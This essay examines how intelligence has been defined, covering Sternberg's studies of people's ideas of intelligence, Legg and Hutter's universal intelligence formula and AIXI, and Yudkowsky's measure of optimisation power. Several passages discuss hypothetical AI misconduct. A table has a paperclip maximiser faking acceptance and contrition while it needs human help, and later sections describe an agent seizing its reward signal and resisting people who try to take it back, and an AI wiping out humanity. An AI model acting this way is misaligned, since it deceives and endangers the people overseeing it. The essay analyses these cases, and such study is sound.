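Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines think by taking a poll. A poll is a more reasonable way to find out what people mean by "intelligent", and psychologists had started using polls for this by the end of the 1970s. The idea behind their work came from Ulric Neisser, a founder of cognitive psychology. In 1979 he applied Rosch's work to intelligence, proposing that "intelligent person" has no defining criteria and that people call someone intelligent to the extent that that person resembles a prototype.

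Sternberg (1980), in *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, tried to find out what the prototype contains. He and three colleagues published the work as a journal article the following year. They first asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for a train to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. They then asked experts on intelligence and a separate group of laypeople, none of them students, to rate how characteristic each behaviour was of an ideally intelligent person and how important it was in defining intelligence.

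The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. The laypeople's ratings produced three groups. The first was practical problem-solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem. The second was verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well. The third was social competence, such as accepting others for what they are and admitting mistakes. The experts' ratings produced similar groups, which is a little surprising because the intelligence tests that experts had designed mostly ignored social competence.

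The laypeople also rated themselves and took an IQ test. The closer their self-ratings came to the ideal prototype, the higher they tended to score. The correlation was 0.52, which means that resemblance to the prototype was associated with about 27% of the variation in scores. In a further experiment, people rated the intelligence of fictitious characters from written descriptions and appeared to use the same prototype.

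Five years later, Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, repeated the exercise with different people and added creativity and wisdom for comparison. He asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, along with 17 residents of New Haven, to list the behaviours of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. He kept every behaviour that at least two people in a group had mentioned, which gave him 156 from the laypeople and between 107 and 138 from each group of professors. New groups of 30 laypeople and between 65 and 85 professors from each field then rated the behaviours from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic) to 9 (extremely characteristic). Well under half of the professors sent the questionnaire returned it, so those who did may not have been typical.

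People within each group agreed closely with one another, but the groups emphasized different abilities. Each profession seems to have imagined somebody who would do well in it. Philosophers thought an intelligent person could follow a complicated argument, find the subtle mistake in it and produce a counterexample. Physicists cared more about precise mathematical thinking.

In another experiment, 40 Yale students sorted the 40 behaviours that laypeople had rated most characteristic of intelligence, grouping those likely to occur in the same person. Problem-solving and verbal ability appeared again, along with a cluster close to social competence, which included listening to all sides of an issue. Sternberg also found a cluster he called goal orientation and attainment, which included being motivated by goals, seeing opportunities and knowing when to take them.

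Thirty adults also compared themselves with the ideal and took a non-verbal intelligence test. The two measures correlated at 0.48, close to the earlier result. Sternberg took this as a sign that the popular picture of intelligence and the psychologists' tests reflected the same thing, though he acknowledged that both could be wrong. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the theories behind the tests grew partly out of psychologists' own everyday ideas about intelligence.

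The clearest evidence that people use a prototype comes from letters of recommendation. Sternberg wrote 54 short letters about imaginary people. One described a man called Gerald, who had "the ability to grasp complex situations" and attached importance to well-presented ideas. To predict how intelligent each person would seem, Sternberg averaged the ratings that the earlier group of laypeople had given to the behaviours in the letter. He then asked 40 other adults to read the letters, and their ratings of intelligence had a correlation of 0.89 with his predictions. The readers hardly distinguished intelligence from wisdom, as their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.94.

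Still, a concept can have both a prototype and a definition, as "odd number" does. The studies show how people judge the intelligence of other humans, and Neisser's claim that there is nothing more to the concept than a prototype goes beyond that evidence.

### Other places, other prototypes

Sternberg warned that the agreement he had found was limited to one culture, and later work supports this. In their review *Human Abilities*, Sternberg and Kaufman report that many cultures do not share the Western emphasis on quick thinking, and that some distrust work done very fast. They also describe two Chinese philosophical traditions. In the Confucian tradition, an intelligent person is benevolent, does what is right, and learns with enthusiasm throughout life. Taoists put more weight on humility, self-knowledge and freedom from conventional standards of judgment.

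Differences also appear within a single town. Räty and Snellman (1992), in *Does Gender Make Any Difference?*, sent a questionnaire to people in Joensuu in eastern Finland, and 152 replied. Each thought of an intelligent adult they knew and rated how well 80 characteristics described that person. The largest factor was cooperative social skill, which included taking others into consideration and being ready to help. It accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 9 per cent for problem-solving. The larger share means that the people they had in mind differed more in social skill, not that the Finns thought it more important. Problem-solving received the highest average rating, for both men and women.

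The respondents described intelligent men and women somewhat differently, though, crediting the women with more social skill. When choosing an example of an intelligent person, 69 per cent of the men and 57 per cent of the women thought of a man. Räty and Snellman borrowed their method from a Japanese study by Azuma and Kashiwagi, which had found similar patterns. So when people compare someone with the typical intelligent person, they may partly be measuring how much that person resembles a man.

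### The paperclip maximiser and the typical intelligent person

The following illustration compares the paperclip maximiser with the American prototype on nine behaviours from the 1981 lists. Nobody in these studies rated a machine, so the verdicts are guesses about how the maximiser would act.

| Behaviour | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|
| Reasons logically and well | Displays it |
| Identifies connections among ideas | Displays it |
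| Sees all aspects of a problem | Displays it, though it gives weight only to those that affect the number of paperclips |
| Speaks clearly and articulately | Displays it whenever speaking is useful |
| Is verbally fluent | Displays it |
| Converses well | Displays it, as a way of getting what it needs |
| Accepts others for what they are | Fakes it for as long as it needs their help |
| Admits mistakes | Corrects its errors about facts, fakes contrition when that helps, and never admits that its goal was a mistake |
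| Displays interest in the world at large | Lacks it, apart from what bears on paperclips |

The machine does very well on problem-solving and verbal ability, and badly on social competence. A letter of recommendation that mentioned only the first six behaviours would probably earn it a high rating for intelligence. Someone who had met the machine while it still needed human help might honestly add the last three. The lookup table would also rate highly, since it converses very well and admits its mistakes if Aunt Bertha would have admitted hers. A machine can match a prototype made up of behaviours as easily as it can fool Turing's judge. If people changed their minds on learning how the table worked, their picture of an intelligent person must have included something they never thought to list.

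Sternberg's way of predicting the ratings also includes no necessary condition. It takes an average, so a person can make up for a weakness in one respect with strengths in others. On this account, never questioning its goal makes the maximiser less like the typical intelligent person, but does not rule out its being intelligent.

The behaviours that Sternberg published for intelligence in 1985 do not include questioning one's goals either, though several concern having goals and reaching them. Questioning society's norms and assumptions appears under creativity, and fairness and concern for others appear under wisdom. These lists might suggest that the maximiser is intelligent but unwise, although people were describing other people and may have left out the ability to reconsider one's aims because they took it for granted. The readers of the letters hardly separated intelligence from wisdom,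 so they might well have rated a character with no concern for others as less intelligent.

A Confucian would have a more direct reason to rate the machine lower, because it isn't benevolent or concerned with doing what is right. A Taoist might give it some credit for ignoring conventional standards and then withdraw that credit because it lacks humility, but neither judgment would change how the machine makes paperclips.

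## Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, 2007

Sternberg asked people what an intelligent person is like, but Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, wanted a definition that would also apply to dogs, robots and machines much smarter than any human. Their equation gives every possible agent, meaning anything that acts, a score between 0 and 1.

### From seventy definitions to one sentence

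Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including one of their own. Three features kept coming up. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it has to do with how well the agent succeeds at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these features and took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

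Many of the experts mentioned reasoning, planning or learning, but Legg and Hutter left these out because they regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities. An agent without them would do badly in many environments. An agent that did well using abilities humans don't have would be just as intelligent.

The experts agreed less than this suggests. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the sentence into mathematics. It derives the sentence from ten definitions that they considered similar. One is a later definition by Sternberg, that intelligence is skill in achieving whatever you want in life within your own culture. Legg and Hutter found several other definitions too vague to help. For instance, defining intelligence as abstract thinking only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking, and a definition that mentions "knowledge possessed" might count a library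 as intelligent.

Some definitions in the collection also include elements that Legg and Hutter's sentence leaves out. The psychologist Stoddard wanted intelligent activities to have social value. L. L. Thurstone described a capacity to hold back an instinctive response and rethink it. The AI researcher H. Nakashima held that an intelligent system has to acquire its standards for handling information properly, because nobody can specify them in advance. None of the 70 definitions explicitly requires an intelligent being to be able to question its final goals, but these three come closer than Legg and Hutter's does.

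The equation is also older than the survey. Hutter had already described an ideal agent called AIXI and a way of ranking agents that put AIXI at the top. The equation comes from that ranking, and he and Legg published a short account of it in 2005. So although their argument starts from expert agreement, they use the experts' definitions mainly to justify calling what the equation measures "intelligence".

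This makes the equation more a replacement for the everyday concept than a summary of it. A summary would have had to report the experts' disagreements and could not have settled questions that none of them raised, such as how much success at a simple game should count compared with success at chess. In Carnap's terms, the experts' remarks identify the explicandum, and the equation is the explicatum. Legg and Hutter more or less accept this. They admit that it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively correct, and point out that a machine with a high score would be powerful and flexible whether or not one accepts that the score measures intelligence.

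### The parts of the equation

Legg and Hutter start with an agent, written π, and an environment, written μ, which take turns sending each other signals. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends observations and a reward from 0 to 1. Formally, the agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment is a similar rule for the next observation and reward, and the definition doesn't depend on how either of them works inside.

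Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round a player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the coins as they land are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

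The reward takes the place of an instruction. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog in words, but can teach it by giving the dog food at the right moments. Legg and Hutter wanted to test each agent on many goals, and an agent with a built-in goal would have only that one.

The next part, V(π, μ), is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Which of two agents collects more can depend on the number of rounds. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads 90 to 36, but after 640 rounds they are level, and from then on the explorer is ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want to decide how patient an agent should be, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How each environment spreads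 its rewards over time then determines how much early success counts.

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This covers chess, coin-tossing and, as far as anyone knows, the physical universe. There are infinitely many such environments, so they couldn't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter needed a principle for weighting them.

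Legg and Hutter chose Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. If a test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. People who answer 10 have chosen the simpler rule, usually without thinking about it.

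Legg and Hutter measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, written K. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine, a universal computer that plays much the same role as a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits has high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. An environment μ has complexity K(μ) and is given a weight of 2 to the power −K(μ), so each extra bit of complexity halves its weight.

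Multiplying the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight, and adding up the results, gives the agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Summing performance over many environments limits the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you answer yes, and he keeps it if you answer no. After twelve notes, any sensible person is answering yes, but on the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer no and survive. That person does better in this environment, but would do worse in the many simpler ones where a pattern that has held twelve times continues.

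### AIXI and the missing cut-off

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which one it is in, and gives each an initial probability equal to its weight in the equation. After each observation and reward, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the environments that predicted them well and lower that of the rest. It then considers every future that might follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI doesn't get the highest score in every environment, but no agent can have a higher weighted total, because AIXI plans with the same weights that the equation uses.

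Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every input, and even if one could, working through all those futures would be impractical. Legg and Hutter value AIXI as an upper limit and as a description of what a perfect artificial intelligence would do.

Below that limit, the equation gives only degrees of intelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every agent scores more than 0 and less than 1, because one computable environment gives full reward whatever the agent does and another never gives any. If any score above 0 were enough for intelligence, a stone would be intelligent, since it counts as an agent that always does the same thing. One can choose the reference machine so that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half, but that doesn't determine how far above one half an agent must score to count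 as intelligent.

In 2026, Legg and Hutter were still using the scale in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report they wrote with twelve others (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026). They say they don't need an exact threshold because intelligence is a continuum. They count a system as having human-level general intelligence if it matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They call it superintelligent if it outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything, and suggest imagining tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on a single problem. The equation defines what it means to be further along the scale, but its inventors and their colleagues set both cut-offs by comparing machines with people, the paradigm case.

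Nobody knows where the paradigm case, an ordinary human adult, falls on the scale. Legg and Hutter expected humans to do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure about complex ones, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. They thought people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. If an ordinary adult scored below a program that everyone considers stupid, most people would probably conclude that the formula was wrong.

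### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are 3, 5 and 8 bits long. A specialist gets full reward in C and none in A or B. A generalist gets half the possible reward in all three.

| Environment | Bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
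| C | 8 | 2⁻⁸ = 0.0039 | 1 | 0.5 |

The specialist's score is 1 × 0.0039 = 0.0039. The generalist's score is 0.5 × (0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.0039) = 0.080, about twenty times as high. Legg and Hutter wanted this result because the specialist is useless outside one complicated task.

Changing the reference machine can reverse this ranking, because a program's length depends on which commands are built into the language. If C were chess, its program would be very short in a language with a command for chess. If C takes 2 bits on the new machine, A takes 5 and B takes 8, the specialist scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 and the generalist scores 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.03125 + 0.0039) = 0.143. The specialist now ranks as more intelligent, although both agents behave exactly as before.

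Changing machines usually has little effect on Kolmogorov complexity, but it can have a large effect on the weights. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so changing machines alters K by at most the length of the interpreter. In the example, no environment's complexity changes by more than 6 bits, which would be trivial for an object whose shortest program is a million bits long. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so 6 bits are enough to make C count 64 times as much as before.

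### How far a change of machine can go

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents compare. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed how large the effect could be with other machines. A machine can be built that runs any chosen environment when given the one-digit program "1" and requires the program for every other environment to begin with eleven zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together weigh less than a thousandth. If the chosen environment is chess, an agent's score is very nearly half of what it earns at chess.

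Hibbard also questioned the use of Occam's razor. A short program is better than a long one when the program is an answer, such as a theory that explains some observations. But the programs in the equation are more like exam questions, and longer programs pose harder questions, which arguably should count for more. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer simple hypotheses to do well on average, so they gave simple environments more weight. As a result, hard problems have little effect on the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the rest almost completely determines an agent's score.

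In 2015, Leike and Hutter went further than Hibbard. They proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum. For the agent that does nothing, they give a weight of one half to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then never gives reward again. They scale down the weights of all other environments to a small total, say half of one per cent. They call the result a dogmatic prior because the fear of hell, here the permanent loss of reward, keeps an agent faithful to an arbitrary doctrine.

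An AIXI that starts from this prior will obey the doctrine. Doing something earns reward only if the threat is empty, and AIXI assigns that such a low probability that it values disobedience at less than 0.01. Doing nothing is worth more than that unless its prospects are already terrible. AIXI also never learns that the threat is empty, because an agent that obeys can't distinguish the threatening environment from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter showed that such an AIXI can score close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary machine.

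Leike and Hutter could also make AIXI score badly without changing AIXI itself, by changing how the measure weights environments. In one possible environment, the action AIXI would take first leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

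The same weights cause much less trouble when a machine only has to predict. A predictor is shown the right answer after each guess, so a bad choice of reference machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. An agent sees only the results of what it does, so if its starting assumptions keep it from trying something, it may never learn that those assumptions were wrong. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) also locates the problem in the move from predicting to acting, and argues that a claim about how well software performs is really about the software together with whatever interprets its output.

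According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), mathematicians who work with Kolmogorov complexity normally deal with the choice of universal machine by accepting only theorems that hold for every such machine. Very few claims about universal intelligence would meet this standard. In the worked example, neither "the generalist is more intelligent" nor "the specialist is more intelligent" would count as a result.

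Nobody would seriously choose a machine that rates doing nothing as highly intelligent, but it is hard to say what is wrong with that machine without mentioning its absurd ranking of agents. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Requiring a machine and some standard machine to simulate each other with short programs may not rule out the dogmatic machine either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine can simulate the standard one with about 7 extra bits, and the program for the reverse needn't be long if the doctrine is as simple as "do nothing". Someone would also have to choose the standard machine.

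For now, people reject the dogmatic machine because they already know that doing nothing isn't intelligent. That is sensible, but it uses examples to choose between versions of the formula. Legg and Hutter had hoped that basing the measure on computation would free it from the judgements that people bring to ordinary intelligence tests.

### Weights that fit our world

Hibbard first tried to repair the formula by making everything finite. Physics gives some support for this, since by one estimate the universe holds at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information and so can be in only finitely many states. Hibbard replaced the infinite list of programs with finite-state machines, set a minimum and a maximum number of states, and gave equal weight to all machines of the same size. The minimum stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score. Larger environments can count for more than smaller ones.

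Hibbard proved that the repair has a serious flaw. If no environment ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that gives a high reward for a certain action in a certain state, another is identical except that it gives a low reward there. The agent meets that state only once and can't tell in advance which of the two environments it is in, so every action brings the same reward on average over the whole set. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 for programs that search for the best solution to a problem. Our own universe may meet Hibbard's condition, since the second law of thermodynamics suggests that it never repeats a state exactly.

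Some critics have used the 1997 theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their equation doesn't use. Hibbard's result shows why the weights matter. When all environments count equally, the past is no guide to the future, so intelligence doesn't help. A useful measure therefore has to favour environments in which learning helps, which leaves open who decides which environments those are.

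Hibbard finally proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, setting limits on the length of the programs, and using numbers for actions and observations. In short programs that do arithmetic, similar actions tend to have similar effects, much as they do in the physical world. Hibbard reasoned that our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in this world, so a good measure should favour environments that resemble it.

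Several recent proposals also question or change how the formula selects or weights tasks. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy that computing needs, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. This makes the score easy to calculate, but somebody has to write the list. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them. Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the tasks to those of present or future human interest, or giving these more weight. They concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and propose collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. They also say their own use of the score is "not literal".

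Another idea is to average over all universal machines instead of choosing one. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studied this for prediction and proved that every such average is equivalent to picking some single machine. The choice of machine becomes a choice of how much weight each machine gets in the average. Young's method does have the advantage that it can learn. As it receives more data, it shifts weight towards the machines that predict the data well, and its average excess error shrinks towards zero. A measure of intelligence that borrowed this idea would depend less on the initial choice and more on the data.

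All these repairs make the measure less universal. A score that depends on human interests or on data from our world no longer treats all computable environments impartially, as the original was meant to. That trade-off may be worthwhile for anyone who mainly wants to know what a machine could do in our world.

Others have changed more than the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* compares agents with one another instead of giving each a number, though it says these comparisons are even harder to compute than Legg and Hutter's score. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects to scoring software apart from the body and hardware that carry out its decisions. Bennett instead calls one whole system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This needs no weights, but it can't rank two systems when each can do something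 the other can't, as with the specialist and the generalist if completing a task means earning full reward.

### The cost of computing, and an agent that nobody can build

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent can take a billion years over each move without lowering its score. Many researchers think the formula therefore leaves out something essential. Newell and Simon, Ray Kurzweil and Wang all include limits on time or resources in their definitions, and Chollet's later measure focuses on how efficiently a system acquires skills.

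Legg and Hutter call conditions about limited resources or efficiency "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited resources are unavoidable, every real agent has them and the definition needn't mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent just because they had so much power. Similarly, if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as important but separate, and point out that their measure rewards agents that learn quickly from little data.

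The rat is a good reply to anyone who would divide ability by brain size. It is less effective against Newell and Simon's idea that intelligence exists to avoid searching through too many possibilities, because an agent with unlimited time could search them all and would not need to be clever. Hutter has described AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and on computing time per move. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) contrasts it with universal intelligence, which takes no account of the agent's own computation. But AIXItl is a design for an agent and does not change how the score is calculated. Leaving computation out of the score may be the right choice for questions of danger. The cost of computing affects which machines people can build and run, but once a machine is running, what it can do matters more than how efficiently it does it.

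A different complaint is that the score can't be computed. Legg and Hutter answer it by separating a definition from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, though no test can check for every regularity. If they instead defined randomness as passing some fixed set of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the ideal first and then look for ways to improve the tests for it.

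Legg and Hutter's definition can't be applied exactly, so it is useful only if approximations to it are informative. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a related test, the C-Test, which asks people to continue sequences of letters and grades each question by a computable kind of complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j (answer m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (answer g) has a complexity of 12. Each question has one answer much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the choice of reference machine less important. But the test requires people only to predict, not to act. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness made a preliminary attempt at a practical test of agents and found that building one from the equation is not straightforward.

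AIXI also can't consider the possibility that the world contains another AIXI, or that it is itself part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and isn't itself computable. Genewein and colleagues report that recent work has extended the theory of AIXI to agents that are part of their environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops such a theory for many agents learning together, still warns that a bad choice of initial weights can keep AIXI from ever learning to act well.

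### Scoring the cases

Legg and Hutter discuss Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened. Deep Blue earns a high reward in one fairly complicated environment and very little in the rest, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have earned reward after each observation, repeats the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. They didn't score a pocket calculator, but it is even more specialised, because it keeps doing sums whatever reward it gets. It should therefore score very low on any ordinary reference machine, though it could come near the top on one chosen to favour it.

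The crude program also ranks below one that looks further ahead. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small immediate reward. Climbing gives none, but sliding down on the next move earns a reward more than five times the total for resting on both moves. A program that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, except for occasional random climbs, while one that considers the next two rewards keeps climbing. In simple cases like these, the equation's rankings match what most people would say.

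Legg and Hutter's formula can give a high score to a lookup table, which Block would not call intelligent. Block's machine stores only an hour of conversation, but a larger table could in principle store AIXI's moves. Leike and Hutter use such a table in a proof. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less, so a table that copies AIXI for long enough scores almost as high. If each reward counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, copying 90 moves is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Even with only two possible signals from the environment at each step, the table would need more than 10²⁷ entries, and there is no general method for working them out.

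Legg and Hutter were aware of Block's argument and replied that they "simply do not care" whether an agent works by a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. This reply is consistent, but anyone who shares Block's view of the table will take it as proof that a high score isn't sufficient for intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a formula that is meant to agree with Block about the table. The formula divides the logarithm of a count of what a system can do by the size of the system, and for a lookup table the size includes every entry. A table that grows with each new question it can answer therefore gets a very low value.

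Current language models are hard to score for a different reason. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing in particular, while a language model has already learned from enormous amounts of text. They say one should compare AIXI either with the model's whole training process, or with the finished model after giving AIXI the same text to learn from.

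The paperclip maximiser could score very high or quite low, depending on how its makers gave it its goal. Suppose first that it is an agent like AIXI and makes paperclips because its environment rewards it for each one. In another environment, the same agent would play chess or cure diseases. It would score very high, and its indifference to everything except reward wouldn't lower its score. If it questioned whether paperclips were worth making, and made fewer as a result, it would lose reward. Reflection on goals raises the score only when it increases reward. Bennett notes that Legg and Hutter's definition implicitly endorses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence as separable from goals. But the definition assumes this separation, so a high score can't be evidence that very capable machines would keep whatever goals they began with.

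An agent that maximises reward might not keep making paperclips, either. Legg and Hutter admit that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards would give itself the maximum for ever, and they compare this to a person taking drugs. A machine rewarded for making paperclips would stop making them once it found a way to seize the reward signal, though it might still be dangerous to anyone who tried to take the signal back.

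The paperclip maximiser in the usual story wants paperclips, not reward. In an environment that rewards winning at chess, it will play well only if it expects winning to lead to more paperclips. It could be as good at planning and science as AIXI and still collect little reward in most environments, so its score might be low. Legg and Hutter suggest in passing that a more accurate framework would separate the goal from the environment. A tester could then give the same planning ability different goals and measure how well it achieved each one. The maximiser's abilities would get the high score they seem to deserve, but that score would measure the planning ability, not the machine with its one fixed goal.

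Natural selection is hard to score with Legg and Hutter's formula because it isn't clear what its actions, observations and rewards would be. Even if mutations count as its actions and surviving offspring as its reward, mutations don't become more useful because earlier ones succeeded, whereas an intelligent agent uses past rewards to choose its next action. A programmer who breeds chess-playing programs by keeping the winners supplies a goal and a reward that nature doesn't have. Legg and Hutter come closest to discussing natural selection when they remark that if the number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation is easier to apply to natural selection because it doesn't require an agent. It measures, in bits, how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved.

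## Yudkowsky's move from "intelligence" to "optimisation", 2008 to 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came to this measure by thinking about natural selection and an unfinished science-fiction story. He recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that in 2002 he was writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and that he thought of the two as opposites. Natural selection has no foresight and can test a variation only on real animals, while a person can look ahead and test ideas in imagination. He still pictured an AI as much like a human mind.

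The story involved a device that forces a chosen outcome to happen without thinking or evolving. If the outcome is C, then B, which leads to C, must also happen, and so must A, which leads to B. Yudkowsky now had three things to compare instead of two, and he saw that human minds, natural selection and the device all limit the future to a small part of what could have happened. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. The gold-making wand is another example.

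Many AI researchers already defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but Yudkowsky preferred this way of speaking because he thought the word "goal" makes people imagine somebody who wants something. It then seems natural to ask whether the agent is wise enough to choose between goals, or whether it will realise that its goals aren't what its programmers meant. Those questions make little sense for the device in the story. Thinking this way also changed his mind about an AI design of his own from 1997, which he decided would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

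In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the idea of a powerful optimisation process is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If an AI breaks into the internet, builds molecular machines and wipes out everyone in the solar system, "you are still dead", even if you had insisted that it was only a mechanism and so not really intelligent. An AI with little power to steer the future can't do much harm or good, whatever we call it.

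This argument is convincing about a machine that has already acted. It helps less in predicting whether a very capable machine would act that way, because the device in the story is a poor guide to minds that do science and make plans. Adult humans also steer the future, but they sometimes reconsider where to steer it. One reader objected that their own mind did not work as the essay described. Yudkowsky granted that humans are not consistent maximisers of anything, which means that humans, the standard example of intelligence, fit the new concept only roughly.

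### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's example of a product of optimisation is a Toyota Corolla. It contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would give you a car. A few arrangements would give you a better car, so the Corolla is not optimal, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns this idea into a number:

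1. Rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst, according to the preferences of the process.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened.
3. Divide by the total number of possible outcomes.
4. Take minus the logarithm to base 2.

Optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

A process whose outcome is in the best 1 in 1,024 of possible outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. One in a million is about 20 bits, and each further bit halves the share. Outcomes short of the best also count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the power is 2 bits.

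Somebody has to supply the ranking and the way of counting. Suppose a room has ten light switches, which allow 1,024 settings, and a visitor leaves every light on.

| Ranking | Way of counting | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lights on is better | All settings count equally | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Only the first light matters, and on is better | All settings count equally | 512 in 1,024 | 1 |
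| Fewer lights on is better | All settings count equally | 1,024 in 1,024 | 0 |
| More lights on is better | Each total, from 0 to 10 lights, counts equally | 1 in 11 | 3.5 |
| More lights on is better | Each light, left alone, is on nine times in ten | about 35 in 100 | 1.5 |

The visitor does the same thing in every row. The last row treats optimisation as a departure from what would have happened anyway, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses using such a default to weight the outcomes, since they can't be counted when there are infinitely many. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) raises a similar worry about saying that a result is so good it would take a million random tries to match, because it isn't clear what counts as a random try. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence has a similar gap, which they fill by choosing a reference machine.

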